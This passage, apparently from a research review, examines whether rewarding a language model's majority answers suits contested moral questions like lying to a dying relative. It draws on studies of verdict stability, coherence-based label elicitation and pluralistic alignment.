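Semantic Voting, the method Jiang and colleagues use for translations and summaries, replaces yes-or-no matching with degrees of similarity. A program converts each of 64 answers into a list of numbers and keeps only the largest cluster of similar answers, $C$. It then scores each answer in the cluster by its average similarity to the others:

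$$S(a_j) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{k \neq j} \mathrm{sim}(a_j, a_k)$$

The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers within the same cluster become the preferred and rejected halves of a training pair. If the five defences of the lie formed the largest cluster, training would favour the most typical defence over the least typical one, and the three objections would play no part. The clusters might not match the verdicts, because a similarity score could easily group "it is permissible to lie to her" with "it is not permissible to lie to her", which shares almost every word.

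### One verdict, several reasons

Suppose the eight samples about the dying relative give these invented reasons.

| Samples | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Permissible | The lie spares her distress |
| 2 | Permissible | She once said she would not want to know |
| 1 | Permissible | The truth could no longer help her decide anything |
| 3 | Not permissible | Deceiving her fails to respect her |

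"Permissible" wins five to three if the samples are grouped by verdict alone, but "not permissible" wins if they are grouped by verdict and reason, because its three samples then form the largest group. In EMPO, which verdict wins could depend on the prompt. The comparison ignores the reasons if the prompt asks for only a verdict in the box, but it would probably put answers with different reasons in separate groups if the prompt asks for a verdict and a one-sentence justification.

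Neither grouping is clearly right. The first grouping produces a usable recommendation, but it combines answers whose reasons would support different conclusions in a slightly different case. If the relative had always insisted on hearing the truth, the second reason would no longer support the lie, but the first reason still might.

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon (2026) collected verdicts and supporting reasons from people and models on 500 cases in five areas of morality. The models often chose the same verdict as most of the human annotators, but even then they differed from the annotators in how much they relied on considerations such as harm, respect, justice and keeping promises.

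Grouping answers by reason also has a weakness, because a model's stated reasons depend on when the prompt asks for them. Samway and colleagues sorted the reasons models gave in their 640 dilemmas into 16 types. Models appealed more to duties and fairness when they reasoned before deciding, and more to consequences, such as the number of lives saved, when they decided first and explained afterwards. A developer who grouped answers by reason could therefore get a different majority by asking for the reasons after the decision instead of before it.

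### Samples, models and people

Answers to a moral question can vary between samples from one model, between different models, and between people. Low variation in one of these doesn't imply low variation in the others.

In the study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 96.1% of the disputes, and DeepSeek V3 did so on 86.6%. But on average, two different models agreed on only 70.8% of the disputes. Someone who sampled only GPT-4.1 would have seen almost none of that disagreement. Sampling other models would reveal it, but models also share errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

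Taking more samples from one model gives a better estimate of how that model responds to the prompt, but no information about anyone else, because all the samples come from the same parameters. In an opinion poll, by contrast, the answers come from many people with different lives, so a larger poll gives a better estimate of what the public thinks.

The sampling temperature can change the size of the majority even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model states its verdict in a single token, without reasoning first, and gives "permissible" a probability of 60% and "not permissible" 40% at a temperature of 1. At temperature $T$, the odds of 1.5 to 1 become $1.5^{1/T}$ to 1. The share of votes for "permissible" rises to 73% at a temperature of 0.4, to 88% at 0.2 and to 100% at zero. When the model reasons first, temperature also affects every token of the reasoning, so the effect on the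 verdict is harder to predict.

The other influences are the text a model learned from, any later training on people's preferences, and the prompt. They are difficult to separate. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out that a chatty first-person story and a formal third-person report can contain the same moral facts but resemble very different parts of the training data. Rewording the prompt may therefore change which learned patterns produce the verdict.

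### Clear and ambiguous cases

If vote share reflects moral difficulty, a model's samples should agree on easy cases and split on hard ones. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced MoralChoice, which tests this with 687 low-ambiguity cases, such as whether a driver should slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit them, and 680 high-ambiguity ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life.

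For the low-ambiguity set, three annotators judged each case, and the researchers removed any the annotators found ambiguous. They built the high-ambiguity set by pairing two actions that are both open to objection, so its ambiguity comes from the design of the cases, not from measured disagreement among people.

They put each case to 28 models in six forms, combining three styles of question with both orders of the two actions. They sampled each form of the ambiguous cases ten times at a temperature of 1, which gave 60 answers per case from each model. The clear cases gave 30 each.

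The six forms matter because a 50–50 split can have two causes. One model might choose each action half of the time however the question is presented. Another might always choose whichever action comes first, so its samples would be unanimous in either order, but reversing the order would reverse its verdict. A reversal caused only by the order of the options is called a presentation flip. To separate these cases, Scherrer and colleagues measured variation within each form separately from variation between forms. They found that the smallest OpenAI models were confident within a form but inconsistent across forms.

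Most of the 28 models favoured the commonsense action in the clear cases and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones, as one would hope. (Some of the uncertainty may be an artefact, because the researchers recorded an even split when a model gave no valid answer to a question form.) There were exceptions in both sets:

- **Clear cases.** In one case, a basketball player can pretend to be fouled to win a free throw. At least seven models chose the pretence at least 75% of the time, although the annotators had preferred fair play.
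- **Ambiguous cases.** Seven models, nearly all of them large commercial ones, showed a clear preference in most cases. On average, their answers were about as uneven as an 80–20 split.

Four of those seven models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also tended to prefer the same actions in the ambiguous cases, with correlations of at least 0.75 between every pair. All four strongly favoured refusing to help the mother die. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences produced these leanings. Consistent with this, the open models they tested had no such training and were less decided. But the two groups also differed in size and training data, and the study did not compare the same model before and after preference training.

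### Telling the same story differently

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested how stable models' verdicts are when the underlying conflict stays the same. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models assigned blame to the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or said they needed more information. The temperature was 0.4 throughout. Another model then rewrote the posts in 11 ways. In a separate test, the researchers changed the instructions rather than the posts.

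| What changed | Verdicts that changed (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (any disagreement among three runs) | 8.3 |
| A trivial detail or a single sentence | 7.5 |
| An added or altered remark meant to sway the verdict | 10.8 |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3 |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8 |
| Instructions moved to the system message | 22.5 |
| No instructions, only the story | 55.0 |

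Developers usually put standing instructions in the system message, a separate block of text. Moving the same instructions there adds no moral information, but it changed 39% of the verdicts from GPT-4.1, the model whose repeated runs almost always agreed.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the instructions matter more than anything in the story. The last row supports this, but the two rows above it are not directly comparable with the changes to the story. To test the instructions, they used 100 original posts, selected so that each of four verdicts was equally common. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were by far the most stable. The smaller set therefore had a larger share of disputes whose verdicts were easy to change.

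The 55% also depends on how the responses were sorted. Without instructions, models often gave sympathetic advice and no verdict, and another model had to sort their responses into the five categories. Some of the changes must be sorting errors, but the share of responses that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, which is too large a drop for sorting errors to explain. A vote taken by forced choice may be a poor guide to the advice the same model gives in an ordinary conversation.

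Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that retelling a story in the third person can make someone seem more distant or more responsible, so some changes of verdict may be reasonable when the point of view changes. A change of verdict is harder to defend when only the position of the instructions differs.

Agreement between samples did give some warning of instability. Disputes on which a model's repeated verdicts varied were also more likely to change verdict when the story was rewritten, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.49 in the paper's detailed results. (The abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71.)

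### Contradictions under one moral theory

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested whether models reason consistently when the prompt stays within one moral theory. They wrote four dilemmas and framed each in three ways, in terms of duties, consequences or virtues. Each framing had three versions, which made 36 prompts in total, and they gave these to three fairly small models. Gemini and human annotators translated the responses into logical statements, and the researchers looked for contradictions between responses to different versions of the same framing.

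The paper's headline figure, a contradiction rate of up to 78%, comes from a single dilemma framed in terms of duties, where seven of nine pairs of responses conflicted. Across all the paper's tables, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%.

The dilemma with the 78% rate closely resembles the lie to the dying relative. A woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her he is at the grocery store. One version of the prompt describes the lie as a violation of the duty to tell the truth and asks whether "this" is morally correct. Another describes telling the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect her, and asks the same question. The two versions ask about opposite actions, and each is worded against the action it describes, so they differ much more than two wordings of one question would.

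Some of the contradictions are also slight. In one example, both of Llama's responses say that the right choice depends on the circumstances. Nokhiz and colleagues find a mismatch because one response refers to motives and consequences, while the other refers to weighing honesty against harm. The study is reasonable evidence that the principles a model states shift with the framing. It doesn't show that verdicts reverse 78% of the time, because the researchers did not count reversals.

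### Do models split where people split?

To compare a model with people, researchers need many human judgements of the same dilemma. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) samples the model once for every human judgement, so a dilemma that 100 people have judged gets 100 samples. It then measures the gap between the two shares that call the action acceptable:

$$\Delta = \left|P^{\text{human}}(\text{acceptable}) - P^{\text{model}}(\text{acceptable})\right|$$

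Matching the percentage of people who hold a view is a different standard from agreeing with the majority. Suppose 55% of people find an action acceptable. If a model calls it acceptable in 95% of its samples, its majority answer matches theirs, but the percentages differ by 40 points. At 45% of samples, the model's majority answer would be the opposite of theirs, with a difference of only 10 points.

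*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared people and models on dilemmas about which patient should receive a kidney. The models' answers varied much less than the people's, and the models tended to give a single recommendation even where people persistently disagreed. In such cases, a large majority of samples would be a poor guide to how much people agree.

The results in MoralChoice are somewhat more favourable, since most models' answers were more split on ambiguous cases than on clear ones. But telling these cases apart is easier than matching how evenly people are divided, and the large commercial models often strongly favoured one answer even in ambiguous cases. Together, the two studies suggest that vote share can sometimes show that a question is hard, but that a high vote share is weak evidence that people agree.

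One objection to these comparisons is that a single model should not have to behave like a crowd. *Who Gets the Kidney?* replies that many people put similar questions to the same deployed system, so the distribution of its answers matters. That is a good reason to measure the distribution, but a small gap between the model's answers and people's can be misleading. A model could match a 55–45 split among people by choosing almost at random, and two users with the same problem could then get opposite advice for no reason.

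### Reading a 90% vote

Suppose the answer in 58 of 64 samples, or about 90%, is that the lie to the dying relative is permissible. If the samples came from one fixed prompt and temperature, the model's long-run share of "permissible" answers is probably between 81% and 96%. That estimate helps a developer predict what answers users will get in exactly that setting.

The prediction may fail if the setting changes. A model that chooses the first option nine times out of ten, whatever that option is, would give the same 58 votes, but if the options were reversed, it would vote 90% of the time that the lie is wrong. Asking in both orders would expose this. Rewriting the story could also change the verdict. From curves fitted to their data, van Nuenen and Sachdeva give the chance of a changed verdict at two levels of uncertainty. A 90–10 split falls between those levels, and interpolating suggests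 a chance of very roughly 20% to 40%, depending on the model.

No one can convert the 90% into a probability that the lie is permissible either, because a contested moral question has no accepted answer key. Bahuguna could check vote shares on science questions against such a key.

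## Are there good reasons to reward agreement on contested moral questions?

A developer could defend rewarding agreement on contested moral questions in three ways. The majority answer might track moral truth, rewarding it might make the model's views more coherent, or majority rule might be a fair way to settle a dispute. The coherence argument is the strongest, but it supports rewarding verdicts that fit together across different cases, and a majority vote does not check for that fit. None of the three arguments gives a good reason to reward the most common verdict on a single contested question.

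### Votes as evidence of moral truth

The argument from truth extends Condorcet's jury theorem to ethics. If there is a correct answer about whether a lie to a dying relative is permissible, each sample is more likely to be right than wrong, and the samples' errors are sufficiently independent, then the majority answer from a large number of samples is probably right.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that it is a category error to treat moral questions as if they had a single answer that anyone can check. They criticise Delphi, a 2021 language model that gives moral verdicts on short descriptions of actions. They contrast ethics with a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close to the true weight.

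That objection combines two claims. Philosophers can believe in moral truths while accepting that there is no way to measure them. But without such a measure, it is hard to establish competence and independence, because researchers usually test both against an answer key.

A developer could test competence on clear moral cases, but the result may not carry over to contested ones. Results did not carry over from grade-school mathematics to GPQA's science questions, where vote share was a much poorer guide to accuracy. Contested moral questions also differ from clear ones because they more often involve conflicts between considerations such as honesty and kindness.

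Researchers could also train a model only on text written before the abolition of slavery and see whether its majority verdicts anticipated later views. This test assumes that those later views are correct. Most people would accept that for slavery, but Talat and colleagues doubt that later generations will think any better of our moral judgments than we do of past ones.

A researcher could also check whether the model gets the facts right and draws valid conclusions from them. That would be good evidence about its reasoning, but two people can agree on every fact about the dying relative and still disagree about the lie.

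Taking more samples can't make up for a lack of evidence that the model is competent, because the samples show only which verdict it favors. If both verdicts seemed equally likely before the vote, and the model had a 50% chance of favoring the true one on this question, the winning verdict still has only a 50% chance of being true.

Whether models make their errors independently is just as hard to check, because counting shared errors also requires an answer key. The four commercial models that tended to agree on MoralChoice's ambiguous cases could have agreed because they had all found the truth or because they had all picked up the same bias from similar training. Agreement between models trained on text from very different cultures would be better evidence, though it couldn't rule out a mistake common to most human writing.

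### Fitting many verdicts together

A model can be consistent by giving the same verdict each time it answers a question, or by giving compatible verdicts on different questions. Majority rewards directly encourage only the first kind of consistency. Suppose a model says in every sample that a daughter may lie to her dying mother about the prognosis, but that a son may not tell his dying father the same lie. The model earns the full reward on both questions, even though its verdicts conflict unless the two cases differ in some other way.

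In 1971, the philosopher John Rawls introduced reflective equilibrium, a process in which the fit between judgments is central. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes it as repeatedly revising one's principles and judgments about cases until they no longer conflict.

For example, someone who believes that deception is always wrong might notice that they approve of surprise parties. They could stop approving of the parties, or they could narrow the principle to deceptions that the deceived person would object to. Under the narrower principle, whether it is wrong to lie to the dying relative depends on what she would have wanted. This process can overturn a judgment the person was completely confident in, whereas rewarding the majority answer to a single question only strengthens the verdict that is already most common.

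*Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023), an audit of Delphi's answers on American political controversies, describes Delphi as an attempt to implement Rawls's "decision procedure" by fine-tuning a language model on crowd-sourced moral judgments. Fine-tuning fits a model to those judgments, but it has no step in which someone reconsiders a judgment because it conflicts with another.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

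*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does reconsider labels in light of others. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) takes a set of claims and searches for true-or-false labels that fit together according to a pretrained model. The developer then fine-tunes the model on those labels.

The main part of the score is mutual predictability:

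$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a claim, $y_i$ is its label and $D$ is the set of labelled claims. To score one label, the program gives the model all the other claims with their labels and measures the probability the model assigns to that label. The total of these scores is high when each label is easy to predict from the others.

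Labelling every claim "true" would also make each label easy to guess. Wen and colleagues therefore subtract the number of logical contradictions, $\mathcal{I}(D)$:

$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. For instance, two different answers to the same math problem can't both be correct, and response A can't be better than response B while B is better than A.

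One example in the paper has four claims about harm. Two say that lying is more harmless than honesty and the reverse. The other two say that hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code and the reverse. If exactly one claim in each pair is true, four labellings remain:

- Two of them favour honesty but also test-hacking, or lying but also correct code. These fit no obvious single idea of harm, so their labels are hard to predict from each other.
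- One favours honesty and correct code.
- One favours lying and test-hacking, which is just as free of contradiction.

The method chooses the labelling that favours honesty and correct code because it matches what the pretrained model already associates with the word "harmless", and the logical check has no effect on that choice.

There are far too many possible labellings to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

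1. It gives random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. It picks a claim, which may already have a label, and gives it the label the model finds most probable in view of the others.
3. It looks for contradictions and replaces the conflicting labels with the consistent pair that scores best.
4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less often as the search goes on.

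Because labels can change, starting with wrong ones does limited damage. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy dropped only moderately when all the initial labels were wrong.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of Llama 3 models fine-tuned on labels from three sources. For the last column, Wen and colleagues sampled OpenAI's GPT-4o ten times per claim and took the majority answer.

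| Task | Reference labels | ICM labels | Majority of GPT-4o samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a GSM8K problem correct? | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 |

ICM came within about one point of the reference labels on three tasks and beat them on Alpaca. It also did better than majority voting on all four tasks, but the ICM labels came from Llama and the votes from GPT-4o, so the comparison is between models as well as methods.

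Alpaca is the closest of these tasks to moral judgment. Each reference label for training came from one crowd-worker, while each test answer was the majority choice of four people. The model agreed with that majority 68.0% of the time, slightly more often than a model trained on the single-worker labels did. Such agreement is useful for predicting what people prefer, but it can't show who is right when they disagree.

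Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, then trained an assistant on the resulting rewards. On average, it matched an assistant trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic reward model did the scoring, so the result shows that the assistant met Anthropic's existing standards. Under the paper's approach to alignment, people would still write the principles an assistant should follow and check that the model interprets them as intended.

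### Concepts the model lacks or confuses

Wen and colleagues built a test that they expected ICM to fail. They paired poems so that only one in each pair mentioned the sun, and counted that poem as the better one. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than random guessing, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem involves the sun. The method brings out only concepts already prominent in the model. It could likewise miss moral considerations that get little attention in the training text, such as the interests of people who rarely appear in it.

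A model's labels can also track a prominent concept instead of the one a developer asks for. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods that use no labels for the task. They did not test ICM itself, but they included a related method that needs less compute and repeatedly labels claims using the model's own earlier labels as examples. One experiment used statements from a fact-checking website, each labeled separately for accuracy and political leaning. When the researchers asked which statements were accurate, nearly every method gave labels that matched political leaning more closely than accuracy.

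In another experiment, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to be done. They wanted extreme scores for the mathematics and middling scores for the politics, so they measured what share of the variation in scores came from the mathematics. That share would be close to 100% if every political claim got the same middling score, and 50% if scores for politics varied as much as those for mathematics. It was below 60% for all the methods without task labels, even though some were good at the mathematics. Canavan and colleagues admit that the mixture is unrealistic, and the models judged each claim without reasoning first. Still, a developer who relied on these scores could mistake a contested political opinion for something the model knows.

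### A theory of coherence

Qiu and colleagues offer a theory of why methods like ICM work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

$$\chi = \log_2 P(y_1) + \log_2 P(y_2 \mid y_1) + \log_2 P(y_3 \mid y_1, y_2) + \cdots$$

which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all the answers together. ICM differs slightly, because it predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

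One example shows how coherence can disagree with a majority vote. A model has to choose a sauce for burgers and a sauce for fries. Mayonnaise has a probability of 30% on each question, mustard has 35% for burgers, and ketchup has 35% for fries. If the model answers each question separately, mayonnaise loses both votes. But people who put mayonnaise on one always put it on the other, so mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair, with a joint probability of 30% compared with 17.5% for mustard and ketchup.

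Similarly, a minority verdict on the dying relative could be the most coherent if it fitted better with the model's verdicts on other kinds of deception. Someone who accepts the argument from coherence should then want training to favour the minority verdict, but a majority reward would suppress it.

Qiu and colleagues study training that combines some correctly labelled examples with a penalty on sets of answers that are hard to describe. They prove that, of all such penalties, the one based on the best available approximation to the source of the correct answers gives the highest guaranteed minimum accuracy in a particular worst case. They argue that a pretrained model is that approximation. They caution that a better guarantee doesn't mean better typical performance, and they have not compared their penalty with other kinds.

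Training on coherence alone, with no labelled examples, is closer to what a developer would do with contested moral questions. Qiu and colleagues only conjecture that it achieves the same thing, provided the number of unlabelled questions is suitable. Applying it to ethics raises a further problem, because a pretrained model approximates what people have written. Most writing about arithmetic agrees with the truth, but nobody can check how closely writing about contested moral questions does.

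Revising for coherence can also go too far. In a small experiment on GSM8K, Qiu and colleagues had a one-billion-parameter Llama model repeatedly revise its answers to 100 questions in light of its other answers. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. But accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, and that round came about halfway through, so many runs probably got worse afterward, and finding the best round requires an answer key.

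### Coherent but false

A set of beliefs can fit together perfectly and still be false, as in a well-constructed conspiracy theory. Qiu and colleagues reply that the search for coherence starts from a pretrained model, which has absorbed a great deal of accurate information, so a conspiracy theory that contradicts that information gets a low coherence score. They add that conflict with new observations tends to expose errors, and give the example of the moral defence of slavery, which clashed with the idea of universal human rights.

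The reply is good for factual errors but weaker for slavery, because coherence doesn't determine which of two conflicting beliefs to give up. Many defenders of slavery removed the conflict by denying that enslaved people had those rights. People who rejected slavery needed a reason beyond coherence to keep the principle and drop the institution. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the available evidence always leads to a single equilibrium.

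Two opposing moral views can both be coherent. One person may think we owe honesty to everyone, including the dying, while another thinks preventing distress comes first, and each may apply their view consistently to hundreds of cases. A coherence score would favour the view to which the pretrained model assigns a higher probability, and that probability may only reflect how often people have defended the view in writing.

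The argument from coherence does support the more modest step of penalising contradictions. If a model gives opposite verdicts on two cases that differ only in people's names, at least one verdict should be reconsidered. A developer could penalise the contradiction without deciding which verdict is correct.

### Majority rule as a fair procedure

Majority rule can be fair even when it gives the wrong answer. When people disagree but have to live under one decision, counting their votes equally respects each person's claim to be heard. Those who lose have the same say as those who win, and can try to persuade others before the next vote. This argument doesn't assume that there are moral truths or that voters are competent, but it applies only when there are actual voters.

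A model's samples all come from one set of parameters, so they are not separate voters. They may indirectly reflect the views of the millions of people whose writing the model learned from, but those people do not count equally. Someone who wrote a thousand posts has more influence than someone who wrote none, and developers choose which text to include and how to train the model afterwards.

Delphi was more closely connected to actual people because, according to Talat and colleagues, three crowd-workers judged each example in its training data and the majority decided the label. They still found the representation poor, since the annotators behind the source datasets were mostly white and American. Their deeper objection is that a vote on existing opinions leaves out debate, through which people change each other's minds. They call the result "populism without democracy". They also point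 out that majorities can be unjust, giving the example of parts of Europe where most people are prejudiced against Roma.

Nobody can be held responsible for a majority answer. Talat and colleagues also argue that Delphi's verdicts are hard to contest because they were presented as the voice of the people but represented the views of no particular person or company. A developer who uses majority answers still picks the training data, the wording of the question, the permitted answers and the temperature. Changing any of these can change the majority, so taking a vote doesn't guarantee that the company's own opinions stay out of the model.

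Even a perfectly representative vote would often be unnecessary. A society has to settle on one law on assisted dying because the law binds everyone. But when a woman asks for advice about what to tell her mother, other families don't have to follow the same advice.

### A 55–45 split under four kinds of training

Talat and colleagues argue that any system that gives moral verdicts is prescriptive, even if its designers only meant to describe opinion. One would expect a description of society to include conflicting judgments, but a single verdict can't preserve them. The published version of their paper, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), also calls for machine ethics research centred on transparency, democratic values and accountability. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) make the related objection that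 training on human preferences usually fits the average preference and treats disagreement as noise.

Suppose 55% of people think the lie to the dying relative is permissible and 45% think it isn't, and a model's samples split the same way. If "permissible" wins every vote and each update is complete with $\beta = 1$, as in the earlier example of sharpening, its share rises from 55% to 77%, 90% and 96% over three updates, and approaches 100% with more. But with 64 samples and ties broken at random, "not permissible" wins the first vote about one time in five, and the first update then increases its share instead.

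A distributional target tries to keep the split. Let $q$ be the model's probability of answering "permissible". Training can minimise

$$L(q) = -0.55\log q - 0.45\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $q$ is exactly 0.55. The loss is about 0.69 there and 1.5 at 96%, and it grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1. The majority reward has no such turning point. Once "permissible" is the label, the average reward equals $q$, so more agreement always earns more.

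A developer could also train the model to present several views or to abstain. The table shows what would happen if 100 people asked about the lie after each kind of training had fully succeeded.

| Training target | What the 100 people get |
|---|---|
| Majority verdict | All are told that it is permissible |
| People's distribution of verdicts | About 55 are told that it is permissible and 45 that it is not |
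| Several views | All get the case for each side |
| Abstaining | None gets a verdict |

Training a model on its majority answers leads it to give everyone the same advice. This makes the advice predictable, but the model stops expressing a view that almost half of the public holds.

The distributional target preserves the view in the answers as a whole, but it gives people in identical situations opposite advice by chance. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it mainly for simulating a population, such as when trying out a survey. They note that a general chatbot has no obvious population to match, that many open-ended questions have no data on what people think, and that a harmful opinion will appear as often as people hold it. Where data exists, it comes from opinion surveys, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names OpinionsQA and GlobalOpinionsQA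 as two widely used benchmarks for comparing models with survey responses. The target also has to come from people, because if a model splits 55–45 where people split 80–20, preserving the model's split does not represent those people.

Presenting several views seems better for someone who wants advice. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions the public considers acceptable. The main difficulty is deciding which views are reasonable enough to include. If the range is too wide, the model creates false balance by giving a fringe opinion the same space as a common one. Stating how much support each view has would help, but Sorensen and colleagues say current models struggle to do this. Answers that present several views are also longer, and they don't help a system that has to act on one option.

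*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses reinforcement learning from human feedback to train a single small model to present several views. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a base model with models of particular communities and needed another model to summarise their answers.

Sorensen and colleagues also describe steerable pluralism, in which a model answers from a specified perspective. A user could ask what a Kantian or a Catholic would say about the lie. This avoids choosing one view over the others, but somebody has to decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad label such as a nationality can reduce many people to a stereotype.

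Abstaining avoids endorsing either side, but the woman at the bedside still has to say something to her mother, and abstaining doesn't help her think through what to say. A model that learns to abstain may also do so on questions with clear answers. A majority reward would make this worse, because a model that abstained in every sample would get the maximum reward for perfect agreement among its answers, just as it would by answering "1" to every mathematics problem.

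### Questions with near consensus

Some moral questions are not contested. It would be absurd, for example, to present both sides of torture for amusement. Sorensen and colleagues allow for this by counting an answer as correct if it can be conclusively verified or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would accept it. A single label seems reasonable for uncontested questions. If 98% of people and 98% of a model's samples condemn an act, training the model to condemn it every time suppresses very little disagreement.

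Slavery once had wide support in the United States, which is a reason for caution about rewarding agreement. The requirement to include people of various backgrounds helps, because a survey that included enslaved people would not have found a consensus in favour of slavery. But the definition gives no percentage for an overwhelming majority, so it is unclear whether an 85–15 split would count as a consensus.

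Near consensus among people also doesn't justify using a model's own majority answers as labels. If the model already agrees with almost everyone, majority training has little to correct, and otherwise it reinforces the model's mistake. For example, it would have strengthened the preference for cheating in the models that favoured faking a foul in MoralChoice. To find such mistakes, a developer has to ask people, and can then use their answers as the labels.

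## What has happened when models were pushed towards agreement on moral questions?

In the closest experiments so far, models became more consistent on moral questions or moved towards a shared verdict, but their moral judgment did not clearly improve. Researchers adjusted a model to match others, had copies of a model discuss dilemmas, or rewarded good moral arguments. This evidence is indirect, because none of the majority-vote studies described earlier trained a model on moral dilemmas.

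A direct test would be easy to set up, since the reward that Zuo and colleagues used needs only a final answer that a program can extract. A researcher could take the ambiguous cases from MoralChoice, sample 64 verdicts on each and reward those that match the majority. If every prompt listed the actions in the same order, the reward could strengthen a habit of choosing whichever comes first. Reversing the order in half the prompts for each case would make that habit split the vote evenly, so a small preference for one of the actions could decide the label.

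### Moving a model towards the consensus

In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined the judgments of several models and then adjusted a model that disagreed with the result. They had GPT-4o mini write short, neutral summaries of 42,501 disputes from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also studied. Every model then scored each dispute from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (acceptable) under five approaches to ethics: justice, virtue, deontology (which centres on duties), utilitarianism (which centres on overall welfare) and commonsense morality.

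To form the consensus, they assumed that each dispute has a hidden label, acceptable or unacceptable, and estimated its probability from the scores:

$$\gamma = \frac{\pi\prod_m f_m^{(1)}(a_m)}{\pi\prod_m f_m^{(1)}(a_m)+(1-\pi)\prod_m f_m^{(0)}(a_m)}$$

Here $a_m$ is the score from model $m$, and $\pi$ is the probability of "acceptable" before seeing the scores. The functions $f_m^{(1)}$ and $f_m^{(0)}$ describe how likely the model is to give that score to acceptable and to unacceptable conduct, respectively. The program alternately estimates these functions and the hidden labels until both stop changing. A model whose scores clearly separate the two kinds of conduct has more influence than one whose scores stay near the middle.

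This calculation uses no human judgments, so a model counts as reliable if it fits the pattern in the models' own scores. Multiplying the functions together also assumes that the models' errors are independent once the label is known, so a bias shared by several models is counted several times.

Yuan and colleagues then picked the model that agreed least with the consensus, and the two theories on which that model did worst. They gave the model new tokens for the names of those theories and trained only a small output layer and the numbers that represent the new tokens. They measured success with the F1 score, which is 100% when a model's verdicts match the consensus exactly and falls when the model rejects conduct that is acceptable by consensus or accepts conduct that isn't.

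| Models that formed the consensus | Model adjusted | F1 on deontology | F1 on utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku | Llama2-13B | 37.7 → 59.0 | 41.6 → 49.8 |
| The same four and Moonshot | Llama2-13B | 38.8 → 44.9 | 40.8 → 46.7 |
| Four Llama models | Llama2-7B | 39.8 → 37.9 | 43.1 → 39.1 |

"Better" in this study therefore means closer to the answers the group of models already gave. Yuan and colleagues write that social dilemmas rarely have objectively correct answers, and that they aim for coherence instead of correctness.

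The researchers also make a stronger claim, that a successful adjustment suggests the consensus contains coherent moral knowledge. The adjustment failed in the all-Llama group, where the models agreed poorly, and the researchers take this as a sign that there was little consensus to learn. But a model can learn any regular pattern, including a prejudice. If three of the four models always excused the richer person in a dispute, the fourth could learn to do the same, and its F1 score would rise.

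They also tested whether a bad participant could distort the consensus, by adding a fake model that scored every dispute 0 or 1 at random. A simple average of the scores followed the fake model more closely than any real one, because the fake model's scores were so extreme. Their own method mostly ignored it. This is good protection against noise, but the method could still rate a biased model as reliable because its scores are regular. Yuan and colleagues list as an open question how to tell whether one moral consensus is better than another.

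### How discussion changes the verdict

The models in that study never read each other's answers. Models that discuss a question can reach a verdict that none of them started with. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on moral dilemmas, alone and in groups of two or three copies of the same model.

A model working alone wrote an argument and rated how acceptable an action was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In groups, copies of the model took turns for six rounds. They were prompted to work towards a consensus and to change their ratings if the arguments warranted it. Afterwards, each copy wrote a private reflection and gave a final rating.

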